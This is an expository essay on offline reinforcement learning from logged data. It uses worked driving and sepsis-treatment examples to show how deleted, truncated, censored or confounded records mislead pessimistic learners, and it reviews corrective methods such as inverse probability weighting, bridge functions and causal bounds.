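The *data manifold* is the region of states and actions in which the records lie. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) proposes a penalty that forces a learner back to "the safety of the data manifold". For each logged decision, the method computes the average distance to the ten most similar decisions. The 30 percent of decisions with the smallest average distance form a "Safe Core" and incur no penalty. For the rest, the reward falls as the distance grows. The learner is IQL, an offline algorithm that estimates values only from logged actions.

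Some evidence supports the penalty as a guard against overestimated values. On the hopper's medium-replay log, it raised the average score from 80 to 99 and made results far more consistent between training runs. It made no clear difference for the other two robots.

Wanjari then applied the method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays, using the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. These data do not meet the first premise of the safety corollary, because they include patients who died and the method does not remove unsafe states. A dose that harmed hundreds of similar patients would fall well inside the Safe Core. The analysis also does not establish the other premise, that the log contains a safe course of treatment for every kind of patient.

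Unlike in the hopper data, the length of a hospital record can't stand in for a safety label, because a record can be short when the patient died or when the patient recovered quickly. The penalty also applies to unusual decisions that clinicians actually made, so it lowers the value assigned to a rare but successful treatment. It is likely to affect patients with few similar cases the most.

The study's safety measures compare the policy's doses with the clinicians'. By these measures, the penalised policy was slightly less safe than plain IQL. Its vasopressor doses differed more from the clinicians' (0.57 against 0.50), and it agreed with them a little less often on extreme treatments (97.9 against 98.4 percent). It agreed with them more often on the last few decisions of each stay (86 against 75 percent). Wanjari treats this as a sign of quality even for patients who died, reasoning that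 the clinicians were probably responding to a crisis. The reported improvement over clinicians is a difference of 0.0138 in the learner's own value estimates. None of the measures estimates how many patients would survive under the new policy, and a policy that copied the clinicians exactly would get a perfect safety score even if their treatment had been harmful.

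## When records were filtered or cut short

Deleting the falls from the hopper's log helped the learner stay upright, but in other logs the same kind of deletion hides a danger. Analysts may delete whole runs that ended badly, or only the bad transitions (single steps from one state to the next), as in the Safety Gymnasium test. Supervisors may end a run early to prevent an accident. Records can also go missing without anyone removing them, as when patients who feel worse stop attending follow-up visits. In each case, what the log contains depends partly on what happened after the action.

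### Inclusion as an effect of the action

*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) traces the many distortions that epidemiologists call selection bias to one causal structure. The analyst looks only at records with a certain feature, and that feature is a common *effect* of the action (or one of its causes) and the outcome (or one of its causes). In confounding, by contrast, the action and the outcome share a common *cause*.

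One of their examples is a trial of an HIV drug that has no effect on who develops AIDS. Some treated patients drop out because of side effects, and some patients in both groups drop out because of severe immune damage. A treated patient who stays despite side effects is therefore less likely to have severe damage. With invented numbers, suppose half the patients in each group have severe damage and a 40 percent risk of AIDS, while the rest have a 10 percent risk. In the treated group, 80 percent of the severe cases and 20 percent of the others leave. In the untreated group, 20 percent of the severe cases leave and everyone else stays. Among the patients who remain, 16 percent of the treated and 23 percent of the untreated develop AIDS, so the drug appears to protect against AIDS even though it has no effect.

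Randomising the treatment does not prevent selection bias, because patients drop out afterwards. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, add that this bias is hard to detect in both experiments and observational studies.

### Deleting the crashes

In an invented driving log, a fast run earns 1 and a slow run earns 0.8, unless it ends in a crash, which costs 20. Fast runs crash 10 percent of the time and slow runs 1 percent. The true average rewards are

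fast: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

slow: 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.592

The log starts with 10,000 runs at each speed, and then someone deletes every run that crashed. That leaves 9,000 fast runs averaging 1.0 and 9,900 slow runs averaging 0.8.

A valid penalty for an average of n bounded rewards comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

b = (range of rewards) × √( ln(2/ξ) / 2n )

Suppose the analyst uses the full range of 21, from −20 to 1, and accepts a 5 percent chance (ξ) that the bound fails for each speed. The penalty is then 0.301 for fast driving and 0.287 for slow driving. The lower estimates are 0.70 for fast and 0.51 for slow, so the learner chooses to drive fast. The lower estimate for fast driving is 1.8 above the true value.

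The deletion raised the average for fast driving by 2.1. A penalty could cover an error that large only if the log had started with at most about 205 fast runs.

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) explains why the deletion distorts the comparison even though only the crash affects which runs remain. The outcome depends on speed and on everything else that varies from run to run, such as ice or another driver's mistake. Keeping only the runs without a crash therefore links speed with luck, because the fast drivers who remain are those who met no ice at the wrong moment.

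They also prove that more data cannot solve the problem. Without outside information or further assumptions, an analyst can recover the distribution of outcomes for each action only if, given the action, inclusion in the log is independent of the outcome. The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same selected data. In the driving example, the other world could be one where nobody crashes, nobody deletes anything, and drivers chose to drive slowly a little more often. Its log would be identical, but fast driving would be better there, so no algorithm that sees only the log can choose correctly in both worlds.

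### Ending the run instead

Now suppose the company keeps the crashed runs, but its recorder stops at impact, before the cost appears. The learner must assign a value to these runs. If it uses −20, both averages are correct and it drives slowly. If it uses 0, the averages are 0.9 for fast driving and 0.792 for slow, so it drives fast. It drives fast for any value above −1.2 and slowly for any value below. Both speeds now have 10,000 records and the same penalty, so the record counts don't affect the choice.

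| What happens to the crashes | Average, fast | Average, slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | −1.1 | 0.592 | Slow |
| All deleted | 1.0 | 0.8 | Fast |
| Cut off, ended run worth −20 | −1.1 | 0.592 | Slow |
| Cut off, ended run worth 0 | 0.9 | 0.792 | Fast |
| Half lost, at either speed | −0.11 | 0.70 | Slow |
| 95 percent lost, at either speed | 0.88 | 0.79 | Fast |

A pessimistic algorithm can give an ended run the lowest possible value, which is how pessimistic value iteration learned to avoid lava in Li and colleagues' grid world. But that value has to come from outside the log. The only rewards recorded here are 0.8 and 1, so an analyst who took the minimum from the data would value a crash at 0.8, and the learner would drive fast. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe that designers often pick a number such as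 −10 or −100, and the choice can considerably change a policy's estimated value.

A very low value is also wrong for runs that ended well. The OVISS records stop when a patient recovers or leaves intensive care, so a large penalty on every early ending would reward the policy for keeping patients in intensive care. If a supervisor stopped a run to prevent a crash, the value should reflect what would have happened without the supervisor, who may not be present when the new policy is in use. The log therefore needs to include the reason each run ended.

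In the last two rows of the table, only some records are lost, and the loss does not depend on speed. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl note that this kind of selection does not change the odds ratio. In both rows, as in the full data, the odds of a crash are 11 times higher for fast driving. The ratio shows which speed is more dangerous, but the learner needs the actual risks to weigh the danger against the extra pay. When 95 percent of the crashes are missing, the risk in the remaining records looks small enough to accept.

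### Certain harm and chance harm

Deletion has a different effect if fast driving *always* ends in a crash. All 10,000 fast runs are then deleted, so the data no longer include that state-action pair, and its penalty is as large as it can be. The learner drives slowly even though it has never seen a crash. Pessimism therefore still guards against actions that always cause harm, because deleting the harmful runs leaves no data on those actions.

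If an action causes harm only some of the time, filtering out the harmful records leaves the action in the data but removes the evidence against it. Very frequent harm can leave so few records that the learner still avoids the action, but this protection disappears as the log grows. Suppose 99 percent of fast runs crash and are removed. Of 10,000 fast runs, 100 remain, and the penalty for having so few records is large enough to make the learner drive slowly. If the log started with two million runs at each speed, 20,000 fast runs would remain, and the learner would drive fast.

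Deleting single transitions follows the same pattern. Suppose 10 percent of fast runs skid, every skid ends in a crash, and the analyst deletes only the step from the skid to the crash. The log then contains nothing after a skid, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner avoids driving fast. But if 20 percent of fast runs skid and half of those drivers regain control, the log contains only recoveries after a skid, so skidding looks harmless.

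Whether harm counts as certain or random also depends on which variables the state includes. Suppose driving fast always causes a crash on ice and never does otherwise, and one day in ten is icy. If the log includes the road surface, deletion removes every record of fast driving on ice, and the penalty makes the learner slow down on icy days. If the log omits the road surface, the same crashes look random and the learner drives fast every day. This helps explain why deletion worked for the hopper. The simulator records the robot's full physical state, and the same state and action always produce the same next state. Outcomes are far less predictable when the state is fourteen measurements of a patient in shock.

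Li and colleagues' survival instinct theorem relies on this distinction through its definition of a dataset. The state-action pairs may come from almost any distribution, but each next state s′ must come from the true dynamics, P(s′ | s, a). Deleting records according to s and a alone is consistent with this definition. If someone deletes records according to s′, the next states that remain instead follow

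P_log(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) / (1 − q(s, a))

where q(s,a) is the probability that the action leads to a result that the filter removes. Filtering of this kind also violates compliance.

Adding a train to the driving example shows how Li and colleagues' suggestion to filter out unsafe states can fail. The train earns 0.7 and never crashes, so it is the best choice. After the unsafe states are deleted, the log covers only safe states, and always taking the train is a safe policy that stays within the support. Both stated premises of the safety corollary therefore hold, but the learner still drives fast because fast driving never leads outside the support in the log. In reality, it does so one time in ten.

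One argument for learning from one-sided data is that nobody should have to harm patients to produce examples of what to avoid. This argument is sound if the log lacks bad outcomes because nobody took the dangerous action, but it does not extend to a log from which somebody later removed the bad outcomes.

### Weighting the records that remain

Many losses are less complete than a deliberate deletion, and the standard statistical correction for them is *inverse probability weighting*. Hernán and colleagues describe four untreated women of similar age and immune-cell count, three of whom leave a study. The remaining woman had a one-in-four chance of staying, so she gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and counts for all four. The weighting removes the bias if she is representative of the three who left. This requires the analyst to have recorded every factor that affects both leaving and the outcome,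 which the analyst cannot confirm from the data.

The probability of staying must also be above zero, because if every crashed run is missing, there are no crashes left to weight. Hernán and colleagues raise a further problem with deaths from other causes. Weighting describes a population in which nobody leaves the study, which in a study of Alzheimer's disease would mean that nobody dies of cancer or heart disease.

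Wang and colleagues extend weighting to sequences of decisions in which a patient who leaves never returns. They call the missingness *ignorable* if the recorded history fully explains who leaves. They prove that, in this case, the usual estimate of a policy's value converges to the true value even if the analyst uses only the steps that remain. If leaving depends on the next state or reward, which the log lacks for patients who left, the estimate can stay biased however large the log becomes. The analyst needs outside knowledge to establish which case applies.

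For the harder case, they give each recorded step the weight

1 / [ 1 − λ(s, a, r, s′) ]

where λ is the probability of leaving at that step. To estimate λ, they need a *shadow variable*, something recorded that is related to the missing reward and next state but, once those are given, has no further connection with leaving.

In a simulation where higher rewards made people more likely to leave, the unweighted estimate was too low by about 0.6. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 90 percent of the time with 500 runs of ten steps, but only 82 percent of the time with 1,000 runs, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. The weighted intervals contained the true value in 93 or 94 percent of the larger samples.

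Wang and colleagues then used the MIMIC-III sepsis records, following patients for up to 48 hours in four-hour steps. About 72 percent had incomplete records because they died or left intensive care early. The analysis corrected only for early discharge, using a patient's previous score on a consciousness scale as the shadow variable. Weighting raised the estimated values only slightly, from 2.36 to 2.38 for the clinicians' policy and from 5.00 to 5.12 for a policy learned with Fujimoto and colleagues' method, with a standard error of about 0.6.

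Nobody knows the true values for those patients, so they also took 4,490 complete records and removed later steps according to a rule of their own:

| Policy | Complete records | Shortened, unweighted | Shortened, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Deep Q-network | 2.16 | 1.44 | 2.23 |
| Dueling deep Q-network | 2.37 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| Method of Fujimoto and colleagues | 2.09 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

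Weighting removed most of the bias. The unweighted estimates were too low because the patients who left early were generally doing well. All four policies were underestimated by a similar amount, so the unweighted estimates still ranked them correctly. Losing patients who die would instead make the estimates too high, which is more dangerous. The study set those patients aside because few died within 48 hours. Weighting would not suit them well anyway because, as Hernán and colleagues point out, it would estimate how patients would have done if nobody had died.

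### When only the reward is missing

A hospital may fail to record how a patient feels and still record the next day's blood pressure. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use that next state as the shadow variable, so the analyst doesn't have to find a separate one. They also avoid weights, which can make estimates unstable when some records had little chance of surviving. Instead they look for a *bridge function* g that turns the next state into a stand-in for the reward:

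E[ g(s, a, s′) | r, s, a ] = r

Suppose patients report feeling well (a reward of 1) or unwell (0). Of those who feel well, 80 percent are stable the next day, compared with 30 percent of those who feel unwell. The bridge function must then satisfy

0.8 g(stable) + 0.2 g(unstable) = 1

0.3 g(stable) + 0.7 g(unstable) = 0

which gives g(stable) = 1.4 and g(unstable) = −0.6. If 60 percent of *all* patients are stable the next day, the average reward is 0.6 × 1.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6. Now let 75 percent of the patients who feel well answer the questionnaire, but only 25 percent of those who feel unwell. The average among the answers is 0.82, which is much too high. The analyst can still learn the 80 and 30 percent from the patients who answered, as long as answering depends on how they feel that day and not separately on their condition the day after.

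The method needs the next state to carry enough information about the reward. For example, if equally many patients were stable in both groups, the two equations would contradict each other. Every level of reward must also have some chance of being recorded. The proof's bound on the error further requires the new policy to differ less and less from the logging policy as a run goes on. The method performed well against existing ones in experiments on simulated data and on MIMIC-III sepsis records. It cannot restore deleted runs, because their next states are missing too.

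### Survival times that outlast the record

Studies of survival often end while many patients are still alive. The analyst then knows that these patients lived at least until a certain day, but not how much longer. Statisticians call this *censoring*. Let S(t) be the true probability that a given kind of patient on a given treatment survives beyond time t, and G(t) the probability that the record continues beyond t. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) shows that if an analyst treats the last recorded day as the day of death, the estimate of S(t) converges to S(t) × G(t), which is never more than S(t).

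Estimates that are always too low can still favour the wrong treatment, because the size of the error can differ between treatments. Suppose 80 percent of patients survive a year on a new drug and 70 percent on an old one. Many patients started the new drug recently, so only half of their records could cover a full year, compared with 90 percent for the old drug. If only patients with a full year of recorded survival count as survivors, the estimates are 40 percent for the new drug and 63 percent for the old one. With enough patients on both drugs, a pessimistic penalty based on the number of records would not change this order.

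Kubota and colleagues weight each record that lasts beyond t by the inverse of an estimate of G(t), and combine this with the usual importance weights for the difference between policies. A second version adds a survival model to reduce the variance. This version is unbiased if the censoring model is correct and either the survival model or the logging probabilities are correct. Both versions assume that the time of censoring is independent of the time of death, given what was recorded about the patient and the treatment. That is reasonable if records stop because the study ended, but not if patients leave because they are getting worse.

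They tested the estimators on data from the Starbucks app, where "survival" is the time until a customer's first purchase after an offer. They simulated an environment from these data so that they would know the true answers. The mean squared error fell from 217 with ordinary importance weighting to 12 with the correction, and from 190 to 11 in the versions with an outcome model. The learned policies improved much less. Estimates can be badly wrong about every offer and still rank most of them correctly. The aim was to shorten the time to purchase within a budget, and the corrected method with an outcome model averaged 38.2, compared with 39.1 without the correction.

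### What a record of the filtering would allow

Li and colleagues urge researchers to document how they gathered and cleaned their data. A little documentation would be enough to correct the driver's choice.

If the company notes how many runs it deleted *at each speed*, the analyst knows that 10 percent of the fast runs and 1 percent of the slow ones are missing. Even without knowing why they were deleted, the analyst can assume that each missing run earned between −20 and 1. The average for fast driving then lies between −1.1 and 1.0, and the average for slow driving between 0.592 and 0.802. A learner that compares the lower ends of these ranges chooses to drive slowly. If the company also notes that every deleted run was a crash, the analyst knows both averages exactly.

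Knowing only the total number of missing runs is much less useful. Li and colleagues mention robust learning methods that allow for an adversary who added or removed up to K runs. If the analyst knows only that 1,100 runs are missing, the worst case for fast driving is that all of them were fast runs that crashed, which gives an average of −1.29. The worst case for slow driving gives −1.28, so the two are practically tied.

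Companies that cannot keep every crash record could keep a random tenth and note that fraction. Each kept record would then get a weight of 10, and the estimates would be unbiased, though noisier.

Outside statistics can sometimes replace a record of the filtering. Suppose half the crashed runs are missing regardless of speed, and an insurer reports that 5.5 percent of all runs crashed. The remaining crashes still show the correct mix of speeds, with ten fast runs for every slow one. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl give conditions under which filtered data and an outside rate are enough to recover the true risks. Here, Bayes' theorem gives 10 percent for fast runs and 1 percent for slow ones. This fails if no crashes remain or if the company was more likely to delete crashes at high speed.

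Their results also cover filters that depend on something other than the outcome. If inclusion depends on a characteristic z that existed before the action, such as the region where the driver works, and z also accounts for any confounding, then

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z, included) · P(z)

where y is the outcome. The filtered log supplies the first factor, and a census of all drivers supplies the second. A company that wants to filter its log safely could therefore choose its criteria from what it knew before each run began.

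### Filtered and confounded at once

Hospital logs may have both confounding and selection bias, because clinicians may treat patients according to signs they did not record, and some of the files may then go missing. Bareinboim and Tian point out in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* that an analyst cannot always combine a method for one bias with a method for the other.

Huang and Wu (2024), in *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data*, compute a range for each action's effect. Their algorithm starts from a causal diagram that includes hidden confounders and a variable for inclusion in the log. It splits the effect into factors, calculates those that the filtered data determine, and lets each remaining factor lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The resulting range can be very wide, so the algorithm also looks for another variable that,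 when set together with the action, has a joint effect that can be calculated from the data. For example, if an offer would lead 30 percent of customers to buy when it appears at the top of a page and 10 percent when it appears lower down, its overall effect must lie between 10 and 30 percent, whatever the mix of positions. The algorithm returns the tighter limits from the two methods.

In a test on 30,000 artificial records, about half of which the selection rule excluded, the ranges contained the true effect for all 16 combinations of features. An estimate adjusted only for confounding missed it, as did an unadjusted one. Huang and Wu then let a learner experiment online, using the upper limits to avoid actions that could not be the best. It lost less reward than a learner that started with no prior information, while learners that started from the two biased estimates lost more. A pessimistic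 offline learner would use the lower limits instead. The ranges depend on the diagram, so an analyst who leaves out an arrow from the outcome to inclusion in the log may get a narrow range that excludes the true effect.

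## When the people who acted knew more than the record shows

A log with no missing records and good coverage of every action can still mislead a learner if the people in it acted on something nobody wrote down. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or even impossible. The invented log of 1,000 patients became misleading in this way when its severity column was removed. In that log the drug was also the less common choice, so its penalty was slightly larger. In a second invented log, both actions are equally common, which isolates the effect of hidden confounding.

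### Two equally common actions

Half of the patients in the new log are severely ill and half are mildly ill, but the log does not record which. Clinicians can tell at the bedside. They treat 90 percent of the severe cases and 10 percent of the mild ones, so half of all patients receive treatment. Survival depends on both severity and treatment:

| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60% | 30% |
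| Mild | 95% | 90% |

Treatment helps both groups. But nine in ten treated patients are severe cases, and nine in ten untreated patients are mild ones, so the survival rates in the log are

treat: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635

wait: 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.84

If a policy treated everyone, or no one, half of the patients concerned would be severe cases. The true values are therefore

treat: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775

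wait: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60

The log makes treatment look 14 points worse than it is and waiting 24 points better. The general formula is in a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*. With u for the hidden factor,

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u P(u | s, a) · E[R | s, a, u]

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u P(u | s) · E[R | s, a, u]

A learner estimates the first line from the log, while the second describes what happens when a policy sets the action. They differ only in the weights on u. In the example, the weight on severe illness among treated patients is 0.9 in the first line and 0.5 in the second.

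The two lines agree if u does not affect the action or does not affect the outcome. Missing information alone therefore does not cause confounding. If the clinicians had chosen each patient's treatment by coin toss, the log would still lack severity, and a learner could not tailor treatment to it, but the estimates of 0.775 and 0.60 would be correct.

The bias grows as these clinicians get better at recognising severe illness, because their choices then follow severity more closely. Suppose they treat a share p of the severe cases and 1 − p of the mild ones. Once p passes about 0.68, waiting looks better than treatment in the log. Yet actual survival rises from 68.75 percent at p = 0.5 to 73.75 percent at p = 0.9, because more of the treatment goes to the patients who gain most from it.

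### More records, less valid certificates

Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and let the log contain n records of each action. The 95 percent Hoeffding penalty is then the same for both:

b = √( ln(40) / 2n )

Equal penalties cancel in the comparison, so waiting keeps its average lead of 20.5 points whatever the size of the log.

| Records per action | b | Average lower estimate, treat | Average lower estimate, wait |
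|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| True value | | 0.775 | 0.60 |

An analyst may want to use the lower estimate as a guarantee that survival will be at least that high. For waiting, the lower estimate is about 41 percent with ten records per action, which is below the true survival rate. With 1,000 records per action, it is 80 percent, which is 20 points too high. The penalty must be at least 0.24 to cover the error, and it is that large only up to about 32 records per action. Even at 32, sampling variation puts the lower estimate above the true rate in about half of all logs. A hospital with very few records could therefore give a valid guarantee that would become invalid as it collected more of the same data.

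Conservative Q-learning has the same problem. Its penalty depends on how far a policy's choices depart from the logged ones, so it penalizes "always treat" and "always wait" equally and an even mixture of the two not at all. As α increases, the learner moves from always waiting towards the even mixture, and survival rises from 60 percent to at most the mixture's 68.75 percent.

Pessimism would work well if the log recorded severity. With 1,000 patients, the learner would typically treat the severe cases and let the mild ones wait. Only 50 mild patients received treatment, so the penalty for uncertainty would outweigh treatment's five-point advantage for them. Survival would be 75 percent, already better than the clinicians achieve. With about 6,600 patients, the learner would treat everyone.

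### Copying the clinicians

Imitation can fail when a record is incomplete, even though it makes no judgement about which action is better. The log shows only that clinicians treated half of their patients, so a learner that copies them without seeing severity treats a random half of the severe cases and a random half of the mild ones.

| Policy | Survival estimated from the log | True survival |
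|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 84% | 60% |
| Clinicians | 73.75% | 73.75% |
| Copy of the clinicians | 73.75% | 68.75% |
| Always treat | 63.5% | 77.5% |

The copy's distance from the data is zero by any measure based on the recorded states and actions. Yet out of every hundred patients, it loses five whom the clinicians would have saved. An evaluation on the log misses this loss because it estimates the copy's survival rate to be the same as the clinicians'.

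Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) encountered the same problem in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, which used the records of 21,189 intensive care stays. To compare a learned policy with current practice, they modelled the clinicians as a policy that picks each treatment as often as clinicians did in that state. This model's estimated value did not differ significantly from that of giving every patient no vasopressors and the least fluid. They warn that clinicians who know more than the record shows probably achieve better outcomes than the learned policy, even if the learned policy has the higher estimated value.

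A learner can sometimes match an expert who had information it lacks, depending on what that information contributes. In a driving example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a learner that cannot hear car horns can still drive well if its cameras show the cars around it. Without side cameras, every policy available to it earns 0.5, while the human driver earns 1. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a general criterion, applied to the analyst's causal diagram of the task, for whether the diagram and the demonstrations are enough for imitation. If they are not, numerical details of the expert's behaviour can sometimes make imitation possible.

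In the treatment example, a policy that ignores severity can beat the clinicians because treatment helps everyone. Suppose instead that treatment lowered survival among mild cases from 90 to 80 percent. The clinicians would then save 73 percent of patients, while treating everyone would save 70 percent and treating no one 60 percent. No policy that lacked information about severity could match them, however well it learned from the log.

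Some hidden factors are unknown even to the expert. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish factors that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. They handle the noise by using the earlier part of each run as an *instrument*, a recorded variable that helps to predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current noise. The method did better than earlier causal methods in simulated robot tasks, but it depends on the earlier part of the run being unrelated to the current noise.

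### Why the overlap checks pass

The earlier log passed every overlap check without its severity column. The new log passes them by a wider margin, because its recorded propensity is 0.5 for every patient, as in an evenly split randomised trial.

A real trial could produce exactly the same data if the drug cut survival from 84 to 63.5 percent. Waiting would then be the right choice, and no calculation on the log alone can distinguish the two situations.

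The checks would pass even if the clinicians treated every severe case and no mild ones, which would leave no overlap. Recording severity would reveal this, but each added variable makes overlap harder to achieve.

Analysts can sometimes detect information that the record contains but the learner's state leaves out. Liu and colleagues grouped patients into states by ordinary clustering, then compared patients with and without septic shock in the same state. The two groups had received quite different doses of vasopressors, so clinicians were evidently responding to differences the clustering had removed. When Liu and colleagues clustered on combinations of measurements that correlate strongly with treatment and outcome, the two groups' doses within a state were much more alike. This comparison requires a recorded label to divide the patients by, so it can't reveal a factor nobody recorded.

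### What a longer history can add

A patient's earlier record may contain traces of the missing factor. Suppose that severity lasts, and that clinicians decide afresh every hour whether to treat, with the same probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. For simplicity, let survival depend only on severity and the current decision. The two previous decisions then provide a clue:

| Previous two decisions | Share of patients | Severe cases | Survival in the log if treated now | If not treated now |
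|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated both times | 41% | 99% | 60% | 36% |
| Treated once | 18% | 50% | 63.5% | 84% |
| Not treated | 41% | 1% | 91.5% | 89.9% |

In the first and last groups, which hold 82 percent of the patients, comparing outcomes in the log now correctly shows that treatment is better. In the middle group, the clues cancel each other out and the comparison is as misleading as before.

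Past decisions are a clue to severity only because clinicians made them. Once the learned policy makes the decisions, its earlier choices contain no information about severity, and a policy that still relied on them would make mistakes. Earlier measurements are a safer guide because the illness affects them no matter who decides. If severity changed independently every hour, neither would help, and every row of the table would contain 63.5 and 84.

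*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives conditions under which the history is sufficient. It uses the previous and current observations as stand-ins for a hidden context. Certain matrices of probabilities linking these observations and the context must be invertible, which roughly means that different contexts leave distinguishable patterns. This condition fails when the context is drawn afresh at each step. In the paper's simulation, clinicians treated patients for nine hours and knew each patient's lasting risk profile, which the log omitted. A model learned directly from the log predicted the next hour well, but its errors built up over longer periods. The corrected model had smaller errors from the second hour on, but patients benefited only modestly, with the resulting policy earning about 1.4 percent more reward.

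If the hidden factor stays fixed throughout each run, an analyst can also sort the runs into clusters, one for each value of the factor, and learn from the clusters. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) proves that this works when the runs are long enough to tell the clusters apart. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of runs. An intensive care stay with 13 decisions may well be too short.

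Giving the learner a memory does not reliably solve the problem. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, removed some of the sensors from simulated robots and trained learners with and without a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. When one robot, the hopper, lost its four angular velocities, memory raised its best score from 372 to 3,468, presumably because successive angles reveal how fast the joints are turning. When it lost the angles instead, memory raised the score only from 304 to 460. On a four-legged robot and a robotic hand that opens doors, learners with memory did much worse than those without. All of these learners could practise freely, so the results concern missing information rather than confounded records. Confounding would make the task harder.

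### A policy that never left the log

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) used a simulation to show how a policy can take only recorded actions and still be dangerous. Their simulated sepsis patients have four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step, clinicians can give any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home, for a reward of 1, once all four signs are normal and treatment has stopped. A patient with at least three abnormal signs dies, for a reward of −1. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

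The simulated clinicians knew everything about the patient and followed the best possible policy, except that they took a random alternative action 5 percent of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each, then hid glucose and diabetes from the learner. They built a model of the disease by counting what followed each action in the remaining data. They assumed that the patient would die after any action never recorded in a given state, and they confirmed that the learned policy never took such an action. This is the strictest possible pessimism about unrecorded actions, but it does not penalize recorded actions with few examples.

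The learned policy scored higher than the clinicians under both importance weighting and simulation with the learned model. When Oberst and Sontag ran the policy on 1,000 new patients in the real simulator, it did much worse than the clinicians.

To find out why, they replayed individual cases. For each recorded patient, they inferred chance influences that could explain what happened, then worked out what would have happened under the learned policy with the same influences. In about 10 percent of the recorded cases, the patient had died but would probably have lived according to the replay. One of these patients had dangerously low glucose. The learned policy would have stopped all treatment, and the model predicted a quick discharge.

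Oberst and Sontag explain that glucose problems were rare and hidden from the model, so it learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops when the other three signs are normal. The clinicians probably strengthened this pattern, because they could see glucose and had good reason to continue treatment when it was low. The replays came from the same faulty model and were just as optimistic overall. They were useful because they identified particular cases for a doctor to review, and a patient's chart may contain information missing from the log.

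Hidden variables caused only part of the error. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) discusses a version of the experiment in which the learner had the full state. Importance weighting on held-out patients then gave a more accurate estimate, but the learned model still overrated the policy, which the paper attributes to extrapolation from limited data. A count-based penalty could reduce that part of the error.

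Riachi and colleagues also describe a case from real hospitals in which the analysis left out a treatment. Patients with asthma were more likely than others to receive intensive care for pneumonia, so a model that predicts deaths from such records can learn that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

### Conservative methods on confounded records

Juliani and colleagues call hidden confounding "orthogonal" to the coverage problem that conservative Q-learning addresses. Confounding can distort the estimates even for actions that are well represented in the log.

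The researchers tested this on 18 variations of simulated robot tasks. Demonstrators with all their sensors produced the logs, and the researchers removed one or more sensors from both the log and the learner. They used each log to estimate how valuable states were, and added these estimates to the rewards as hints while a new learner practised in the simulator. With hints from CQL, the learner averaged 0.85 times the score it reached without hints. With hints from a method designed for confounding, it averaged 1.29 times that score, although the median was 1.09.

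This is indirect evidence about offline learning, because nobody deployed a policy learned by CQL. In theory, hints of this kind leave the best policy unchanged, so bad ones can only slow or disrupt practice. The main comparison also omits CQL hints from logs with all the sensors. Some of the loss may therefore come from CQL's deliberately low values, which could be a poor guide for a learner that needs to explore.

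*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a more direct test, but with plain Q-learning instead of a conservative method. In the video game Pong, the demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and can't return it. A learner that can't see the opponent overestimates how well centre shots work in general. Across twelve Atari games with parts of the screen hidden, a learner trained on the demonstrator's play averaged 0.10, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. A version with memory averaged 0.09. A method that assumes the worst about cases where the demonstrator took a different action from the one being evaluated averaged 1.04 with the same parts of the screen hidden.

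Confounding may not explain the whole gap. Plain Q-learning on another player's data also suffers from extrapolation error, and a learner that gathered its own data with the same hidden screens reached only 0.13 in the million steps allowed.

Researchers working from clinical data cannot run the learned policy to see what harm it does, but the direction of its recommendations can indicate a problem. Liu and colleagues found that when a state mixes sicker and healthier patients, the learner tends to recommend too little treatment for all of them, because the healthier ones received less and survived more often. They also measured uncertainty by retraining on 100 resampled versions of the data, and on this basis rejected 69.9 percent of the clinicians' actions as inferior, with 99 percent confidence. They caution that resampling cannot detect biases in the data.

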